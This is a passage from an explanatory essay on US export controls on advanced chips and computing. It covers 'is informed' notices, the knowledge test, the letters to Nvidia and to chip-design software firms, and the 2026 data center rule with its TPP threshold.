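The most demanding red flag is number 29, which is not currently in force. BIS added it on September 30, 2025, as part of the "affiliates rule". Under that rule, the restrictions on companies on the Entity List and certain other lists also apply to any company in which they own 50% or more, separately or together. Exporters would therefore have to treat a customer as though it were on the Entity List if one company on the list owned 30% of it and another owned 25%.

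When an exporter knows that a foreign party to the sale has such an owner, red flag 29 imposes an "affirmative duty" to determine the percentage of ownership. If the exporter cannot determine it, it must get any license that a sale to the owner would require, unless an exception applies. It cannot weigh the probabilities instead, as a seller ordinarily can when honest inquiries leave a question unanswered.

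BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year in November 2025. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presented the extension as part of the US-China trade truce. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported a matching move by China, which continued to suspend its restrictions on those entities for two months.

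In the meantime, red flag 29 does not require an exporter to calculate ownership percentages. Part ownership by a company on the Entity List is still a reason to ask who will actually receive the goods, because the published red flags were never exhaustive.

### How an "is informed" notice works

An "is informed" notice replaces the seller's judgment of a sale with the government's. The 2001 text of § 744.2, on nuclear uses, allowed BXA to inform an exporter that specified items needed a license for specified end users. BXA could do so if it had determined that there was an "unacceptable risk" of use in, or diversion to, one of the nuclear activities in that section. The missile section and the chemical and biological section contain similar clauses. BIS (2022) applies a version of the test in § 744.9 to thermal cameras that might be diverted to military use. BIS can also issue notices under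 § 744.23, which covers supercomputers and chip factories.

A risk can be unacceptable even when its probability is far from high. Suppose officials think there is a 15% chance that the bottling plant is a front for a nerve agent factory. A seller with the same estimate would not have knowledge, but the officials could reasonably decide that 15% is too much.

A notice can take several forms:

- **A letter to one company.** Only a senior official can authorize this kind of notice. If BIS gives it orally, it must confirm it in writing within two working days. The requirement binds the company that receives the notice, not its competitors.
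- **An amendment to the EAR.** This binds everyone. In October 2022, BIS (2022) used a rule to inform the public that certain work by Americans on Chinese chips needed a license.
- **A separate notice in the Federal Register,** the government's daily journal of rules and announcements, which some sections of Part 744 allow.
- **An entry on the Entity List.** BXA started the list in 1997 to tell exporters publicly about buyers linked to weapons programs. Its scope is now wider. Under BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities*, the agency can add foreign parties that act, or might act, against US national security or foreign policy interests, as well as addresses with a high risk of diversion.

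BIS also sends "red flag letters", which warn a company about a customer but do not impose a license requirement. The company then has to resolve the warning, and BIS can prove it sent one.

Under the weapons sections, the license requirements based on knowledge apply even if BIS has not sent the exporter a notice. If the Ohio company learns for itself that the plant supplies a nerve agent factory, it cannot defend the sale by pointing out that the plant is not on the Entity List and that no official objected.

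### Was the process in the regulations?

Nilsson said in his speech that the government developed the "informed" process because exporters complained that they did not know which end users and end uses caused concern. He called it a subset of the "know" provision and said it was "not codified in our regulations".

That is wrong about the legal power, because the interim rule of August 1991 already provided for such notices. Nilsson was probably referring to the interagency procedure for deciding when to send a notice. The regulations did not set out that procedure, and it could have developed later at exporters' request.

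He also said that letters went out in response to exporters' questions about particular transactions. The regulations do not limit notices to companies that ask, and the best-known letters have gone to companies that had not asked.

### Letters to chip and software companies

On August 26, 2022, the US government informed Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, that it needed a license to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to Russia or to China, including Hong Kong. The requirement took effect immediately and also covered future chips that matched or exceeded the A100 in both computing performance and the speed of connections between chips. The government cited the risk of military use. Nvidia disclosed the notice in a securities filing on August 31 and said it might affect about $400 million in expected sales to China that quarter. AMD, a competing chip designer, had received a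 similar notice.

Nvidia later sold China a less powerful chip, the H20. On April 9, 2025, the government told the company that the H20 also needed a license for China and the other D:5 countries, because of the risk that buyers would use it in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia warned investors to expect charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments. The actual charge was $4.5 billion, and the company said it could not ship a further $2.5 billion of H20 orders that quarter.

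The chip-design software letters show how much the timing of a notice can matter to competitors. BIS informed Cadence on May 23, 2025, that it needed a license to supply design software to customers in China or to Chinese military end users elsewhere. Its main rival, Synopsys, announced quarterly results on May 28, said that it had received no notice, and kept its financial forecast. Synopsys received its letter the next day and suspended the forecast. In the six days between the letters, Cadence could need a license for a sale that Synopsys could make without one.

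BIS withdrew the restrictions on July 2, after the American and Chinese governments agreed on a framework for easing their trade dispute. The government seems to have used the letters as a bargaining tool, since a change in the risk of military use is unlikely to explain a reversal within six weeks.

### Speed, secrecy and competitors

An "is informed" letter can stop a shipment that is about to leave, whereas a public rule takes time to draft and clear. A letter can also protect intelligence. If an informant has told the government that a bottling plant is a front, a private warning to the seller reveals less than an entry on the Entity List, which the plant's owners can read.

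The second advantage hardly applied to Nvidia. The letters it received covered types of chips and whole countries, so there was no buyer's identity to keep secret, and the company disclosed them within days because it had to inform its shareholders. A privately owned company has no such obligation, so similar letters to smaller firms may never become public.

"Is informed" letters are issued without public comment, which is a drawback, but rules often share it. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual requirement to consult the public before making a rule. BIS extended the suspension of the affiliates rule without considering the comments it had received on that rule, saying it would consider them in later rulemaking. Still, everyone can read a published rule, and competitors have to follow it from the same day. For restrictions on a whole class of products, a letter is therefore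 best used as a stopgap while officials write the rule.

### The 1994 proposal to abolish both tests

Exporters complained about selective notices long before the chip letters. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994) discussed a proposal to eliminate the "knows" and "is informed" tests. Companies objected that the government had warned some of them about bad customers but left their rivals free to sell to those customers. Commerce officials admitted that this sometimes happened and promised to improve.

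The companies also objected that the knowledge test forced them to do intelligence work for the government. The National Association of Manufacturers proposed a single published list of every product, country and end user for which an exporter would need a license. Except in emergencies, the list would include only controls that the other main supplier countries had also agreed to impose.

A published list of every suspect would have made compliance much easier, and governments with fewer intelligence resources could have used it too. But the Office of Technology Assessment warned that publishing the names could expose secret sources, prompt front companies to change their names, and damage innocent firms if the suspicions were wrong. It also noted, though, that refusing a license may itself reveal the government's suspicions to the buyer.

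It also questioned how heavy the burden was. No firm appeared to have been penalized for failing to seek a license for an item it allegedly knew would go to a banned project. The December 1993 guidance did not require companies to run intelligence operations, though it seemed to require a systematic compliance program. Commerce had also specified that the rule for missiles and chemical and biological weapons applied to items "directly employed" in a weapons program, so exporters of goods such as toilet paper and light bulbs did not need to worry about it.

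One compromise was to keep only the "is informed" test, which Germany seemed willing to accept for a common European rule. Officials could still have stopped a dangerous sale they knew about, and sellers would no longer have had to interpret red flags. Another compromise was to apply the knowledge test only to a published list of products significantly useful to weapons programs, which might have removed water pumps from the system.

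Abolishing the knowledge test entirely, as manufacturers proposed, would have let a company lawfully sell any unlisted product to a customer it knew was making nerve agent, provided the customer was not listed either. Keeping the "is informed" test could have stopped such a sale only if officials discovered it in time, and the seller would have had no duty to tell them. Congress did not adopt the proposal, and both tests remain in Part 744.

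## How the rules were extended to advanced computing

The two tests that manufacturers tried to abolish in 1994 later became the basis for controls on computers. The first cases still concerned nuclear weapons. A country that no longer tests its warheads can simulate their explosions on a supercomputer, so processors can help a weapons program as much as furnaces or pumps do.

### Intel and the Tianhe supercomputers

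In August 2014 the Commerce Department informed Intel that it needed a license to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi processors for certain supercomputer projects of Inspur, a Chinese server maker. Intel told The Register (2015) that it applied for the license and that the government refused.

In February 2015, BIS put four Chinese institutions on the Entity List: three national supercomputing centers and the National University of Defense Technology, which later bought design tools from Cadence under an alias. CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects* reported that the four had been involved in building Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer. According to eWeek's *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers*, the interagency committee that chose the four institutions wrote that the machines "are believed to be used in nuclear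 explosive activities".

The 2014 notice stopped Intel's sales, and the listings six months later extended the restriction to its competitors. But by June 2016 China had a faster supercomputer, Sunway TaihuLight, which led the world ranking and ran on Chinese-designed processors.

The government also had a knowledge-based control on processors for military use. According to the eCFR, the official online edition of federal regulations, § 744.17 requires exporters to get a license for fairly ordinary microprocessors if they know, have reason to know or are told by BIS that the chips are for a military end use in certain countries. Like the nuclear rule, this one depends on linking the chips to a particular use, which is difficult when the same computer can be used for both weapons design and weather forecasting.

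### Supercomputers and chip factories as end uses

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped requiring that connection for the largest machines. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* added § 744.23, which made building or operating a supercomputer in China a controlled end use in itself. The EAR defines a supercomputer as a system capable of at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations a second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet.

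Exporters therefore have to find out whether a Chinese laboratory is building a machine of that size, but no longer what it is calculating. The drawback is that a weather center needs a license for its processors just as a weapons institute does. BIS acknowledged that such machines have "multiple uses" but considered the military ones, including those that involve AI, serious enough to justify the control.

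Section 744.23 treats advanced chip factories in the same way. In the 2022 version, a factory in China was advanced if it made any of the following:

- logic chips with non-planar transistors or at the 16/14-nanometer generation or finer;
- DRAM memory chips with a half-pitch of 18 nanometers or less;
- NAND flash memory chips with 128 or more layers.

An exporter needs a license for any item subject to the EAR if it knows that the item will be used to develop or produce chips at such a factory. The Ohio company would need one to sell its cast-iron pump for the factory's cooling system. If the exporter knows that a factory makes chips but cannot tell whether they are advanced, it needs a license only for listed chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology. The missile rule treats an unknown range or payload similarly.

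BIS also extended § 744.6, the section on US persons, to chipmaking. The agency had the power to inform people that an activity needed a license because it could support a weapons program or military intelligence, and it used the October 2022 rule to inform every US person at once. They now needed a license to ship foreign-made items to an advanced Chinese chip factory, or to service them there, if they knew what the items were for. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. In 2023 BIS exempted many Americans working for companies based in the United States or allied countries.

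The link with weapons remained the legal basis for restricting Americans' work, but nobody had to show that a particular factory supplied a weapons program.

### Where the buyer has its headquarters

In January 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) extended the 2022 controls to Macau. But a control on computers in China does not cover a Chinese company's computers in Malaysia. That October, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by introducing a worldwide license requirement for advanced computing items going to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5.

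Group D:5 contains more than 20 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Sudan. Hong Kong counts as part of China under the EAR. Macau is not in the group, so the rules name it separately.

This headquarters test is in § 742.6, among the list-based controls, and does not depend on the seller's knowledge. If a seller honestly mistakes a Chinese-owned firm for a Singaporean one and ships without a required license, BIS can still fine it under strict liability.

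In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips across most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The rule had revised the paragraph containing the headquarters test, so exporters were unsure whether that test still applied. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that the test still applied because the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule. According to STR Trade's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, BIS added that bona fide data center operators otherwise complying with the EAR did not have to stop using or servicing the chips they had.

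By then, the test may have given a Chinese company a better chance of getting a license for chips in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur. Under a policy in the Federal Register (2026) that January, BIS had begun to consider applications to sell some advanced chips to China case by case. The conditions included independent testing, a limit on shipments to China and Macau of half the volume sold to US customers, and screening by the buyer to prevent unauthorized remote use. Chinese-owned companies in other countries still faced a presumption of denial.

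### The presumption for foundries

Foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies design, may not know what they are making. In 2024 TSMC, the largest foundry, stopped supplying the Chinese designer Sophgo after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned out to match one inside an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List.

Under *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security presumes that certain advanced logic chips that a foundry or packaging company wants to export meet the technical threshold in entry 3A090.a of the control list, and that their designer intends them for data centers. The chips then need a license wherever 3A090.a chips do.

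The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) explained in an April amendment that companies could overcome the presumption through a designer that BIS had approved, a designer that met the criteria for "authorized" status, or an approved packaging company. The amendment also postponed an April 13 cutoff in those provisions. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the options for chips whose designers were neither approved nor authorized. According to Morrison Foerster, they now depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

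A pump seller who honestly does not know how a pump will be used does not need a license under a knowledge test, but under the presumption, a foundry that cannot show what a chip is for may need one. The presumption is harsh on small designers with ordinary products, but it is easier to defend than it would be for pumps, because a foundry makes each design to order and can ask about it before production begins.

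### The May 2025 statements

When it abandoned the Diffusion Rule on May 13, 2025, BIS also issued two statements about what companies should assume they know. One concerned three Chinese-designed chips, Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS considered it likely that Huawei had designed them with US software or technology, or had them made with US equipment, without the required licenses. Morrison Foerster described this guidance as passing BIS's knowledge to industry. A company that buys or uses one of these chips, even outside the United States, therefore risks a penalty under General Prohibition Ten. A buyer could still defend itself by showing that the required license existed.

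The other statement concerned companies that rent out computing power. BIS warned that they or their suppliers might need a license if they knew that a customer based in a D:5 country or Macau would use the chips to train an AI model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning covered new exports, new uses of chips already abroad, and support by US persons. BIS was interpreting existing end-use rules, which applied only if the model would be used for a forbidden purpose, so a Malaysian data center could still rent chips to a Chinese retailer to train a shopping assistant.

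### The data center rule

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, removed that condition for large amounts of computing. Under the new § 744.24, an exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced computing items will be used in a data center that gives companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country access to a "significant volume" of computing power. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered there.

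BIS had long held that remote computing was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend controls to remote use (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026).

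Section 744.24 restricts remote use by controlling the chips themselves. The license is for exporting, re-exporting or transferring the hardware, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of that name, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. Under the EAR, a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country counts as a transfer, even if the item does not move. A data center that starts renting enough chips to a Chinese company may therefore need a license.

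The new section has the same basic form as the 1991 rules, but its other terms are quite different.

| | 1991 rules | § 744.23, as first issued in 2022 | § 744.24, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the exporter knows | The item is for missiles or for chemical or biological weapons | The item is for a supercomputer, advanced chip factory or chipmaking equipment | The item is for a data center serving D:5 or Macau companies above the threshold |
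| Official notice | BXA can inform an exporter | BIS can inform an exporter | The rule directs existing providers to get a license within 90 days |
| Items | Any item | Specified chips and computers for supercomputers; any item for advanced chip factories | Advanced computing items, except separate high-bandwidth memory, with related software and technology |
| Places | Listed destinations and projects | China | Data centers anywhere |
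| US persons | Barred from knowingly assisting covered programs | Separate limits on support for advanced chipmaking in § 744.6 | Existing limits on support for weapons and military intelligence still apply |
| License policy | Denial if the export would contribute materially to a weapon | Usually a presumption of denial | Case by case |

BIS still cites weapons as part of its reason for the control. It argues that companies could use this much computing to train or run models that help people develop weapons of mass destruction, conduct cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. The connection to weapons is much weaker than in 2015, when officials believed that two particular computers were being used for nuclear work. Case-by-case review suits this weaker connection better than automatic refusal, because many of the tenants will have harmless purposes.

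BIS stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, rather than BIS, had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan (2026), *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen this happen before.

### How much computing is significant

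The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how much arithmetic a chip can do. To calculate it, BIS counts the chip's maximum multiply-and-add operations in trillions per second, doubles that number because each contains two operations, and multiplies by the length in bits of the numbers involved:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × bit length

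If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from getting a much higher rating simply because it works with shorter, less precise numbers.

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 494.5 trillion of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold. It takes about 2,400 of the older A100, which has a TPP of about 5,000, and about 330 of the newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000.

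A cluster of 760 H100s is small by the standards of leading AI companies but large enough for serious work. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800 chips, which have essentially the same TPP as H100s. The threshold is a little over a third of that. It is also less than half the 26,900,000 TPP worth of chips that the Diffusion Rule would have let many buyers receive each year under a license exception, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. The new threshold, however, applies to computing a company rents rather than chips it receives.

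TPP measures speed, not the total amount of work. A customer that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, while one that rents 800 for a week exceeds it, although the first gets far more computing. Because the threshold is fixed, it will take fewer chips to reach it with each new generation.

Splitting the chips between buildings may not avoid the control, because BIS adds up the computing at "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites that each rent 400 H100s to Chinese companies together exceed the threshold only if they are linked. The firm suggests that operators consider keeping the computing for these customers separate from the rest, and that the industry consider commenting to BIS on the threshold and the method of adding sites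 together.

The EAR's *de minimis* rule normally exempts foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled American content. But under § 744.24, a company cannot use that exemption for a foreign-made server containing covered American chips if the company knows of the forbidden use.

The control does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exception makes a seller's task harder, because the same chips can also train language models. A company such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok, works on both, so a seller can't tell from the tenant's name alone whether the control applies.

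### Can a seller know the future tenants?

Suppose a server maker in Texas sells 2,000 H100s to a Japanese-owned data center in Osaka. If the buyer has shown the seller a signed contract to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company's Tokyo subsidiary, the seller knows of the controlled use and needs a license.

More often, the data center will not have found all its tenants when it orders the chips. The seller may know that Chinese companies rent a lot of computing in Asia, but this does not mean there is a high probability that they will rent at least 760 chips in this building. The seller can probably ship without a license if it has no more specific evidence and has not avoided finding out.

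If the operator accepts the Chinese tenant six months later, § 744.24 requires the operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, to obtain a license for the change of use. This is sensible because the operator knows its customers and the server maker does not. The original sale does not become a violation, but the server maker cannot ignore the new tenant when it sells the data center more chips.

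The operator may also have trouble if its customer is a Singaporean company that resells computing. Section 744.24 covers indirect as well as direct access, so the operator has to consider who gets access through the reseller. BIS says exporters, data centers and foreign foundries must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking whether people in Macau or D:5 countries directly or indirectly own or control them.

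Under the ordinary knowledge standard, a company that sees no red flags has no general duty to investigate. BIS now describes investigation as part of complying with § 744.24, which leaves open what happens to a seller that skips the checks but does not know of any controlled use. BIS's 2025 guidance already recommended written assurances. According to Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, these included a data center's statement that the end user was authorized to operate there. Such a statement is useful evidence about current tenants but of little help in predicting who will rent the chips next year. A contract could help more by requiring the data center to report new tenants from D:5 countries and letting the supplier suspend support if the data center fails to do so.

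Data centers that were already providing these customers with more than the threshold, and want to continue, have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". In May, BIS had told bona fide operators that they could keep using their chips. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements "contestable", with good reason, since BIS's published position since 2009 had been that selling remote computing was not an export.

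The wording of the threat may reflect a legal difficulty. If the chips arrived lawfully and neither their use nor their user has changed, it is hard to identify a new export or transfer for which the operator could be fined. The government can still refuse to let the operator buy more chips. For a data center that needs each new generation of Nvidia processors, that may be a stronger incentive than a fine.

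SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Some of the delayed business may resume if BIS grants licenses. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese companies may train more of their models in China and run them in foreign data centers. That would reduce the rule's effect on training if they can get enough chips in China, though running models on rented chips also counts toward the threshold.

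### Five countries where every buyer counts

Section 744.24 does little about a buyer who lies to an honest seller, or who smuggles the chips into China after delivery. SemiAnalysis estimates that enough restricted Nvidia chips to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached the country.

The November rule addresses that problem with a control based on destination. Exporters now need a license to send advanced computing items to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these countries. The requirement applies even if the seller has no reason to doubt the customer, so the government can examine a sale before the chips leave.

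The rules also burden honest buyers. A supplier needs a license to sell AI servers to a Brazilian hospital group, however well it knows the group. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, but only from the destination control. For example, an American cloud company in Malaysia would still need a license under § 744.24 to rent 1,000 of its H100s to a Chinese AI developer for training.

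The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS has also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the US export control system.
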